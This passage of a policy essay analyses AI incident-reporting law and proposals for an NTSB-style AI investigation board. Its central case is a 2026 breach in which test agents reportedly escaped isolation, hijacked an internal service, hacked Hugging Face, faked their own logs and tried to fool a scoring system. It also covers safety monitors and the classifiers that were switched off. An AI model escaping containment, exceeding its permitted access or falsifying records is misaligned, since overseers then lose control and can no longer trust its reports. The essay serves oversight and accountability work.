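| Deception: against the developer's controls or monitoring | Agents got round OpenAI's isolation and tried to fool its scoring system | Probably |
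| Deception: outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The evaluation measured hacking skill | Probably |
| Deception: demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked an outside company without instructions, but did limited damage | Disputed |

The injury requirement leads to odd results. Even if the agents had copied out the weights of OpenAI's unreleased research model, the category for stolen weights would have applied only if someone had been injured as a result.

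Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood investigators published their findings at the end of August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators found that agents had faked some of their own logs. That looks like deception in any ordinary sense. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not cover OpenAI's test, because it applies only to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure something else.

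The dispute is therefore mainly about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was the hardest to meet, because every improvement in a model's hacking skill raises the risk somewhat and the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Much depends on what "increased" means. If the event itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, the breach probably does not qualify. It may well qualify if the event only has to reveal a higher risk than people had assumed, which seems the more natural reading of "demonstrates".

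A developer that has just discovered a breach is badly placed to judge whether its model was deceptive and what that implies for the risk of mass casualties, yet it must decide both before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to produce the information needed to answer those questions.

### Why California officials said the breach did not count

At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports more than two weeks later, so the evidence of falsified logs was not yet public. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is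 true, but it applies better to a company attacked by hackers than to one whose own models did the hacking.

Newsom's office said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. For its yearly review, the law directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's law is more flexible, because its new office can make rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident.

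Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, since that bill expressly included models acting on their own. But he is defending his own bill, and developers could still have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

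California can act even without a reportable incident, because a large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that they evade oversight. Only the Attorney General can seek fines under the law, and he has announced an investigation into the hack.

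### What OpenAI told the EU

The EU's definition is just as hard to satisfy. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- **Death or serious harm to someone's health.** The breach caused neither.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it recovered, and a site for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure.
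- **Infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.** Data protection would be the likeliest, but the agents seem to have opened hardly any customer content.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The agents copied four private code repositories. Copying leaves the owner with the original, so it is debatable whether this was serious harm to property.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also concludes that the definition arguably excludes the hack. It notes that the European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the Commission's guidance is not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a specific deadline for reporting serious breaches, so it gives the AI Office a better argument than the act alone does. The act may also not cover the research model that ran nearly all the agents in the attack, because Article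 2(8) excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta report that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This may be the strongest argument for the EU's approach. The EU's definition is no clearer than California's, but OpenAI chose to report, and the Office could then demand more. Companies might also find it easier to report doubtful cases because the Commission says in its reporting template that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

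The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach, so it may have trouble penalising the breach itself. That difficulty may not apply to OpenAI's answers to the investigation. The EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with other companies.

### The Medicare portal and notice to the victim

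In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

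OpenAI's wish to get the facts right is a poor reason to keep the victim waiting, though it is understandable when the recipient is a regulator that might act on a mistake. The people who ran the portal needed to know which system the agent had entered, roughly when, and how, so that they could close the hole and check for damage. OpenAI presumably knew most of that when it discovered the breach. It had told Hugging Face on the day it matched the stolen credentials, though by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

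None of the reporting rules in the three states or the EU would clearly have helped in the Medicare case. The access does not seem to have caused the kind of harm that triggers them, and the reports go to authorities in those jurisdictions, not to the owner of the affected system, though one of those authorities might eventually have told Australia. The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so they do not push the developer to look for incidents. About two months passed before OpenAI knew of the access, roughly twice as long as it then took to tell anyone.

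In a similar case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Two reporting schemes from aviation

US aviation has two schemes for reporting events that fall short of disaster, a compulsory one aimed at aircraft operators and a voluntary one aimed mainly at individuals.

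Part 830 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and after certain incidents, even if no one was hurt. These incidents include a flight control malfunction, an in-flight fire, a required crew member becoming too ill to work, the loss of information on more than half of the cockpit displays, and any collision-avoidance alert that the pilots had to obey to avert a substantial risk of collision. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but must file one on an incident only if the NTSB asks. It must also preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them.

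An aircraft operator usually does not have to judge how dangerous the event was. If the display failed, the operator reports it even if the flight landed normally. SB 53 instead requires an estimate of catastrophic risk from a company with an interest in finding it low. However, aviation regulators could draw on decades of accidents to compile their list, and AI regulators would have to guess more and revise theirs often.

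The other scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which is part of why the FAA gave it the job.

The FAA will not use a report to punish the person who made it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will normally not fine the person or suspend their licence. To qualify, the person must have reported within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another violation by them in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

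A scheme like this might have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders who resumed testing in July did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff had seen it. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the law has been violated. An engineer worried about odd messages between agents could not be sure of meeting that test.

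But anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, while only a few companies run tests with tens of thousands of agents, so removing the names from a report might not hide who sent it. A scheme copied from NASA's would protect the person who reported the unexpected result, but it would not cover the company's deliberate decision to turn off its classifiers, which made that result possible.

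### The proposals made after the breach

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the think tank published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Include near misses in compulsory reporting.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
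5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendations about attribution and data are less prominent than the others, but they fit the July case particularly well. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and the outside investigators could not read the messages that OpenAI says it wiped when it rebuilt an internal service on 6 July. A rule like the one requiring airlines to preserve wreckage would have covered those messages if the events of 5 July counted as an incident.

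The industry's own proposal is an exchange called SAFE, which offers no legal protection. Companies would give notice of an incident within four business days and a report within 30 days. For the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI discovered on Monday 20 July, notice would have been due that Friday. If the 30 days also ran from discovery, the report would have been due on 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its own report.

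In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, still found no federal law that clearly required a company to report a breakout, so compliance probably depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

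A day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance. Hoefer reports that the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and so undermines the policies, controls or security measures that keep its task within limits or allow humans to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

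This definition fits the events at OpenAI far better than the states' definition does. The agents that reached the internet without permission in May had compromised a control, and so had those that took over an internal service in July. The guidance also recommends strengthening controls before a system resumes operation, and OpenAI's restart on 7 July did not meet this recommendation.

It is less clear how the definition applies to the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, because the internet connection was open and the models had no barrier to break. The guidance would cover the models' attacks only if the instructions to attack a simulated target count as a policy that limited the task.

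### Whether to wait for harm

The argument for reporting near misses is that harm is rare and arrives late. The events of May and June at OpenAI would have been the most useful to report, yet they had harmed nobody outside the company. The argument against is that there would be too many reports. NHTSA refused to collect near misses from automated cars partly because of the extra work, and AI developers run far more tests than there are test cars on the road. A hacking test will produce hundreds of attempts to go outside the permitted limits, most of which fail.

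A list modeled on Part 830 could limit the number of reports by counting only what an agent succeeded in doing. For example, it might include an agent that connects to a network its developer meant to keep it off, uses credentials nobody gave it, or alters the logs of its own activity. An engineer can check each of these without judging the risk of catastrophe. Under such a list, OpenAI would have had something to report by late May, and Anthropic as soon as it read its January transcripts.

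Developers might look less hard for events that they would then have to report. SB 53's definition creates the same incentive, and Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act encourages some companies to avoid reporting. Requiring developers to keep logs, and letting an auditor read them, would reduce the advantage of not looking.

Matias and Zhang, who study technology and society, also object to basing the reporting duty on computing power, because that overlooks how much autonomy an agent has and what tools it can use. They point to a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto built with openly available models that run on a local computer. The companies in the 2026 incidents build very large models, so the threshold probably did not matter in most of those cases. It may matter soon, because a modest model with good tools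 can do the same things. California only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

### Speed and accuracy

OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If this had clearly been a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack started. A state office that received a short statement on 8 July probably would not have stopped the test by 11 July. A reporting duty is more likely to have helped earlier, because an engineer who had to report the incident to the state might have been more reluctant to restart the test on 7 July.

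Quick reports are often wrong, as NHTSA acknowledged when it gave car companies five days instead of one. Most proposals therefore separate a short notice from a longer report, and the EU's code also requires updates until the developer has resolved the incident. Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage. That seems reasonable for the report to the regulator but not for a warning to the victim, which takes one email or phone call to the right person. A law could set a much shorter deadline for that warning and allow mistakes in the details.

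More time does not guarantee accuracy either. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by rewarding results have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. They also note that incident reports have no standard, so two companies' accounts of the same event may not be comparable.

### Confidentiality and publicity

The states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials will publish anonymised summaries, from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. NHTSA publishes most of what car companies report and names the companies.

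Secrecy is partly justified, because a report might describe a software flaw that others have not fixed or a technique that a hostile group could copy. But victims of a breach and other developers could benefit from getting the information quickly. Because Hugging Face made a public announcement on 16 July, OpenAI knew which attack to compare strange credentials with when it found them four days later. Arnold and Llerena add that outside researchers and employees of rival companies worked out in public which questions OpenAI still had to answer. An anonymised summary a year later would not have helped with either task, and it may not be very anonymous when there are so few large developers.

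Federal officials may not see everything that developers report to states. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to pass incident reports to the federal government, but do not expressly allow them to share the summaries about internal use. New York allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena find the restriction confusing, because internal use is the most likely source of information that matters for national security, and federal agencies are better able to act on it than a state emergency office.

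A reasonable compromise would be to publish the developer's name and the kind of failure soon after an incident report, and hold back technical details until the affected companies have fixed the flaws. Security researchers handle newly discovered software flaws in roughly this way.

### Protection and penalties

A candid report contains the evidence a claimant's lawyer most wants. Hoefer notes that it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. OpenAI's technical report disclosed much of this voluntarily, but its lawyers presumably reviewed it closely first, and the next company may conclude that OpenAI disclosed too much. SAFE would not remove this reason to hold back, because it gives members no protection, and their reports would help competitors while creating evidence against themselves.

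GovAI's proposal to try out safe harbours is sensible, but the protection would need limits. One model is the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions, but not the underlying facts, out of civil claims for damages. A similar rule for AI would stop Hugging Face from using OpenAI's incident report in a lawsuit but still let it demand the logs. Another model is the FAA's refusal to protect deliberate violations. A company that restarts a test after its safeguards have failed has acted deliberately, so reporting the result should not excuse it.

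Penalties work best against omissions like the one in Cruise's crash reports. SB 53 allows fines for failing to report, but its definition of a reportable incident is so unclear that a developer can nearly always claim it thought the incident did not qualify.

New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, which could matter in tests with outside evaluators. Anthropic, for instance, could blame Irregular. The clause does not decide who is responsible, but it shows that the legislature expected responsibility to be shared or disputed. The same section rules out private lawsuits based on the act, so a company attacked by an agent would have to sue under another law.

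### Listing the safeguards that were off

No state requires a developer to report which safeguards it had switched off, and GovAI's seven recommendations do not mention this separately. The EU's code comes closer. The final report that developers submit under it includes an analysis of the causes, covering failures of their safety measures and any ways round them, but a safeguard that the developer turned off on purpose may not count as a failure.

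Arnold and Llerena think a report on the July breach should answer, among other questions, how far the safeguards on the tested models differed from those on public models, and whether OpenAI had secured the test environment adequately. The answers affect what others should conclude from the incident. An agent's escape with its refusals reduced and no monitor watching is a warning about how developers run tests, while an escape with all safeguards on would be a warning about every product built on the same model.

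The requirement would take developers very little work. Someone decided to turn each protection off, so the developer should already have a record, and OpenAI disclosed the main items in its first public statement. A useful list would be longer than OpenAI's, which omitted the monitors the company was using elsewhere to read agents' reasoning. It would also need to state what the developer had relied on instead. Regulators could then compare the replacement with what it replaced, as the NTSB did with Volvo's brakes.

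Developers may object that a list invites blame for a legitimate practice, since capability evaluations need reduced safeguards. That objection is weaker because the form has space for reasons. A larger problem is that the list would contain only what the developer believed. Anthropic would have reported that its classifiers were off and, mistakenly, that its models had no internet access. A rule could deal with that by requiring developers to test each safeguard they claim to rely on before the run begins.

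## Proposals for an AI accident board, up to December 2026

A developer's list of disabled safeguards would show only what the developer believed it had disabled, so someone would have to check it. The NTSB can check this kind of information after a plane crash. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in early September 2026 that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do so for the Hugging Face breach, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. By December, members of Congress had introduced two bills to create such a body.

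### What gives the NTSB its force

The NTSB cannot fine a company, write a rule or ground an aircraft, but it can subpoena documents and witnesses, and its investigators can inspect and test equipment. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records from the moment of an accident. People may move wreckage to reach the injured, prevent further damage or protect the public, but if possible they must first record how it lay with sketches, notes or photographs.

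The NTSB employs only about 400 people, so it cannot keep an expert on every aircraft and train. It therefore uses a party system, in which organisations that know the equipment send engineers to help NTSB staff gather facts. These organisations can also propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on the report. The NTSB can also expel a party, as it did with Tesla in April 2018, after the company published its own explanation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, while the investigation was still under way.

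The NTSB publishes much of its evidence in a public docket, usually before it reaches a conclusion. The docket holds factual reports, interview transcripts and the companies' submissions, so someone who disagrees with the probable cause can argue from the same evidence.

The NTSB also publishes the status of each recommendation it makes. The Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal. Other recipients can ignore a recommendation, but anyone can see that the four the NTSB addressed to governments after the Tempe crash are still open.

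The NTSB's subpoena power probably has most of its effect without being used, because a company that knows the agency can demand a document has little reason to refuse a request for it. METR and Redwood had no such power at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and limited how much they could quote.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried something similar for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, after Russian hackers entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022, with members from government and industry who kept their other jobs.

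The Review Board published three reports. The first, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used across much of the internet. The second, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods. The third, in April 2024, examined a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service that reached the mailboxes of senior US officials. The Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

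Although the Review Board had no subpoena power, its Microsoft report was as blunt as anything the NTSB wrote about Uber. But it depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and the next company might have refused. The board's choice of cases was also questionable. Biden's order required it to begin with SolarWinds, but it began with Log4j and never reviewed SolarWinds.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked Congress to put the Review Board into law. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would still have had the Secretary establish the board inside the department. Senators discussed the board's future at a January 2024 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). One witness, the cybersecurity researcher Herr (2024), pointed out that the first US body for investigating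 civil aviation accidents dated from the 1920s, but that the NTSB took its present form only in the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence.

Congress never passed the bill that would have established the Cyber Safety Review Board in law. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government that had broken into US telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back. An AI board that existed only by executive order could end the same way, possibly in the middle of an inquiry the government found awkward.

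### Proposals from researchers

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. In 2025 Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* what an investigator would need to know. They divided the possible causes into the system itself, the context in which it worked, and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They wanted developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. In the Hugging Face case, the disabled classifiers would probably count as a system cause and the impossible tasks as a contextual one.

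METR made a more demanding proposal in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. It wants these inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiries would then look for the behaviour's origin in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

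The investigations METR proposes would need much more access than it later got at OpenAI. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR suggests ablation tests for the most thorough work, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

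METR addressed this to the companies, which could refuse. Arnold and Llerena wanted Congress to act. Their federal body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, its inquiries would open only on clear triggers and stay within the incident. The law would also protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that several did not investigate the same event. The passages that Common Dreams quotes do not specify the triggers, which would be the hardest part to write. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which raises the same difficulty.

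### The two bills

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability.

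Two House members, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival bill on 18 November. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would need a majority vote to open an inquiry and would have no power to regulate. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that it would have to publish its criteria for selecting cases. Neither outlet mentions a subpoena power.

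| Proposal | What would start an inquiry | Power to get evidence | Secrecy and publication | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The most serious incidents a company logs | Whatever the company allows | Not specified | METR and Redwood did a narrower inquiry at OpenAI; Anthropic has agreed to a longer one |
| Arnold and Llerena | "Clear triggers", not specified | Could compel documents and testimony | Legal protection for some confidential information | A published argument, not a bill |
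| Markey's bill | Major cyber incidents, including hacks by AI agents; near misses | Subpoena | Public reports; anonymised near-miss reports | Introduced in the Senate |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, after a majority vote | Rules on access to information; no subpoena reported | Rules protecting sensitive material | Introduced in the House |

Markey's board would be more independent than the House bill's. The House bill would establish its board in law, unlike the Review Board, but CISA belongs to the department that dismissed the Review Board, and its leaders might control the new board's staff and budget. Fixed terms do not fully protect members either, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

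Markey's board might not have been able to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In Johnson's account, it would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is neither a federal system nor clearly critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a wider remit that includes non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The breach might qualify under that wording. Some of the earlier warnings at OpenAI might also qualify, because the board would examine near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for individuals and organisations to report them.

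Both bills concentrate on computer security, so they leave out some of the harm that tests can cause. Claude's invented tip to the Philadelphia police involved no break-in. If a warehouse robot crushed someone's hand during a test, that would not be a cyber incident either, and the NTSB would have no obvious reason to investigate it.

Other bills from the same months deal with different stages. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which concerns testing models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let DHS order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system and would require incident reports within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing",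 and only systems offered to others. The breach began inside a structured test, and nearly all the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to offer anyone.

Neither board bill had become law by early December, and both lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 unless the current one passes them first. On 3 December the House Homeland Security Committee announced a hearing on the country's resilience against AI threats and major IT failures, but little time remained to pass either bill. Democrats will control both chambers and the power to subpoena from January (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). This probably helps Markey's version, but it may also reduce the demand for a board, because committees can hold their own hearings. A new House caucus on AI safety also plans to assess the causes of incidents through its members'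 contacts in industry and government (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These contacts can supply information quickly, but they do not give the caucus the power to make companies keep their logs.

### The July breach before a board

If an AI board with the NTSB's powers had existed in July 2026, it would have opened an inquiry on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. The board could have sent the distinctive ones to the main AI developers and required each to search its own records. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and did not find its connection to the attack until 20 July, so a formal request might have saved a couple of days.

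Once OpenAI knew it was the source, the board would order it to preserve evidence before repairing anything further.

| What to preserve | What it would help to settle | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, in the exact versions tested | Whether agents would attack again with a safeguard restored | A developer retrains or deletes a model; OpenAI encrypted the research model |
| Agents' transcripts and messages since May | How the behaviour spread, and what a monitor could have seen | OpenAI says it wiped the early messages when it rebuilt a service |
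| The test configuration: instructions, tools, time limits, and which safeguards were on | What the agents had been told and what could stop them | Engineers change settings between runs |
| The approval to switch off the safeguards | Who decided, for what reason, and what they relied on instead | The decision may exist only in a chat message |
| Security alerts and staff messages from May to July | Who knew about the earlier escapes when testing resumed | Some companies delete messages automatically |
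| Training records | Whether training had rewarded this kind of behaviour | A developer may keep only summaries |

Preserving evidence should be easier than after a plane crash in one respect, because engineers can copy a disk before they rebuild the machine. OpenAI had good reason to rebuild its compromised service, and a rule like the one for wreckage would have let it do so after making a copy.

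The approval may be the most useful document for determining responsibility. If the approver wrote that the classifiers could be off because the agents had no route to the internet, the board would know what that person was relying on, and could ask whether anyone told them when agents found a route in May. If nobody wrote anything, the missing record would be a different failure.

The board would then name its parties. OpenAI and Hugging Face would each supply engineers, and so might the maker of the internal software that the agents compromised. The operators of the four other platforms on which the agents obtained credentials might join for part of the work. METR and Redwood could do much the same work as they did in August, but under contract to the board, and OpenAI could no longer decide what they saw or published.

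Investigators would interview the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, and the leaders who restarted it on 7 July. The transcripts would go into the docket, perhaps without the names of junior employees.

### Two drafts of the probable cause

The board's staff might bring its members two versions of the probable cause. Both are invented, but they use facts that OpenAI and the outside investigators have published. The first names the disabled safeguards:

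> The probable cause of the breach was OpenAI's decision to test its models' hacking ability with reduced refusals, production classifiers off, no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and no adequate safeguard in their place. The failure of the isolated test environment and the lack of a clear rule on who could stop a test after a security alert contributed to the breach.

The second names the containment failure:

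> The probable cause of the breach was the failure of OpenAI's isolated test environment. Agents left it through an internal service that OpenAI had put back into use two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the service. The absence of classifiers and monitors contributed to the breach, as did OpenAI's slow response to earlier warnings.

A developer who read the first would think harder before switching off any safeguard, while one who read the second would build a better sandbox and might keep switching safeguards off.

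The but-for test doesn't settle which draft is better, because effective isolation would have prevented the attack and the missing safeguards perhaps would have too. Precedent favours the second draft. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the failure of the last protection, the operator, before the company's decisions, and at OpenAI the last protection was the isolation. But the NTSB also found that Uber had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without replacing their full capabilities, which supports the first draft.

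Evidence of exactly how the agents got out after the restart on 7 July could help the board decide between the two drafts. If they used a route that responders had already seen, or one that a routine check would have found, OpenAI failed to run its containment properly, and the second draft is right to begin there. If they needed flaws that no reasonable check would have revealed, the containment was never strong enough for agents this good at hacking, and the mistake was to rely on it alone, as in the first draft. OpenAI says that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which is its best defence against the second draft but also evidence for the first.

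The board could also rerun the test, which would require a copy of OpenAI's network with the same faulty isolation and a mock Hugging Face. Turning the production classifiers back on would prove very little, because they would block the hacking that the test was meant to measure. It would be more useful to compare the original with a test OpenAI could have run, in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning and an automatic reviewer checked risky actions. The board should use the versions of both that OpenAI had in July, because OpenAI improved its monitor after the breach.

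Suppose that agents attack the mock site in 18 of 20 reruns of the original set-up, but in only 4 of 20 with the monitor and reviewer on. If the added safeguards never provoke an attack, they would have prevented about (18 − 4) / 18, or 78 per cent, of the attacks, which is above the 66 per cent that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau requires for a contributing factor. If agents attacked in 8 of the 20 reruns with the safeguards on, the figure would be 56 per cent, which might meet a civil court's standard but not the Bureau's.

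Twenty reruns would not be enough, however. Four attacks in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 44 per cent, so the share of attacks prevented could be between 51 and 94 per cent (taking the 90 per cent for the original set-up as exact). With 20 attacks in 100 reruns, the range narrows to between 68 and 86 per cent, just clear of the Bureau's threshold. But agents drew one another into the attack, so each rerun would need the whole group of about 1,200. A hundred reruns would take about 120,000 agents, some working for days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its own test, so it could probably do this, but a small federal agency would need the developer's computers or a large budget.

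The agents might also notice that the site was a copy, as Trajectory's agents did, and behave differently. A board would have to weigh the results alongside other evidence.

The members might decide that both drafts start at the wrong point. On 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to use, and it restarted the test with the other safeguards still off. A statement that listed the restart first would cover both failures and place the cause at a moment when people had time to think.

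### Objections to the comparison with transport

Agents misbehave more often than planes crash. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from the main developers acted against their users' intentions, and no board could spend months on each. The NTSB has the same problem with road crashes, which kill tens of thousands of people every year, and it chooses a small number to investigate. If choosing a case takes a majority vote, as under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board could avoid one that embarrasses the majority's party or a powerful company. A better rule might require the board to investigate the most serious incidents, such as an agent's escape into another organisation's systems, and let it choose among the rest.

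Finding staff might be harder. Many of the people who understand these models best work, or used to work, for the companies that a board would investigate. Another House bill of 18 November would have CISA test a programme to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. Contractors could also help if the board paid them. METR and Redwood accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and a similar arrangement would look bad in a federal investigation.

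Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a full account of an attack could teach others how to repeat it, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Transport law bars the NTSB from releasing the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but the agency publishes a transcript of the parts that matter to the accident. An AI board could treat agents' reasoning the same way. Under the cockpit rule, the investigators decide what is relevant, whereas OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to thirty excerpts.

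A board would also depend on the company's own engineers to explain its systems, as the NTSB did in the Tempe case, where Volvo simulated its own brakes and Uber its own improved software. The party system would not remove this dependence, but it would let Hugging Face's engineers question what OpenAI's engineers told the board. People who lie to federal investigators can also go to prison. The board's tools may be a bigger worry, because METR's and Redwood's investigators needed an AI model to read the transcripts and used one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. A board should arrange in advance to use models from several developers, without the classifiers that block research into attacks.

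The NTSB took 20 months to publish its final report on the Tempe crash, and a developer may replace its models several times over that period. But the NTSB published preliminary findings after about two months, and METR's narrower first inquiries would also provide early findings. A late report would still be useful on approvals, alerts and the authority to stop a test, because these change more slowly than models.

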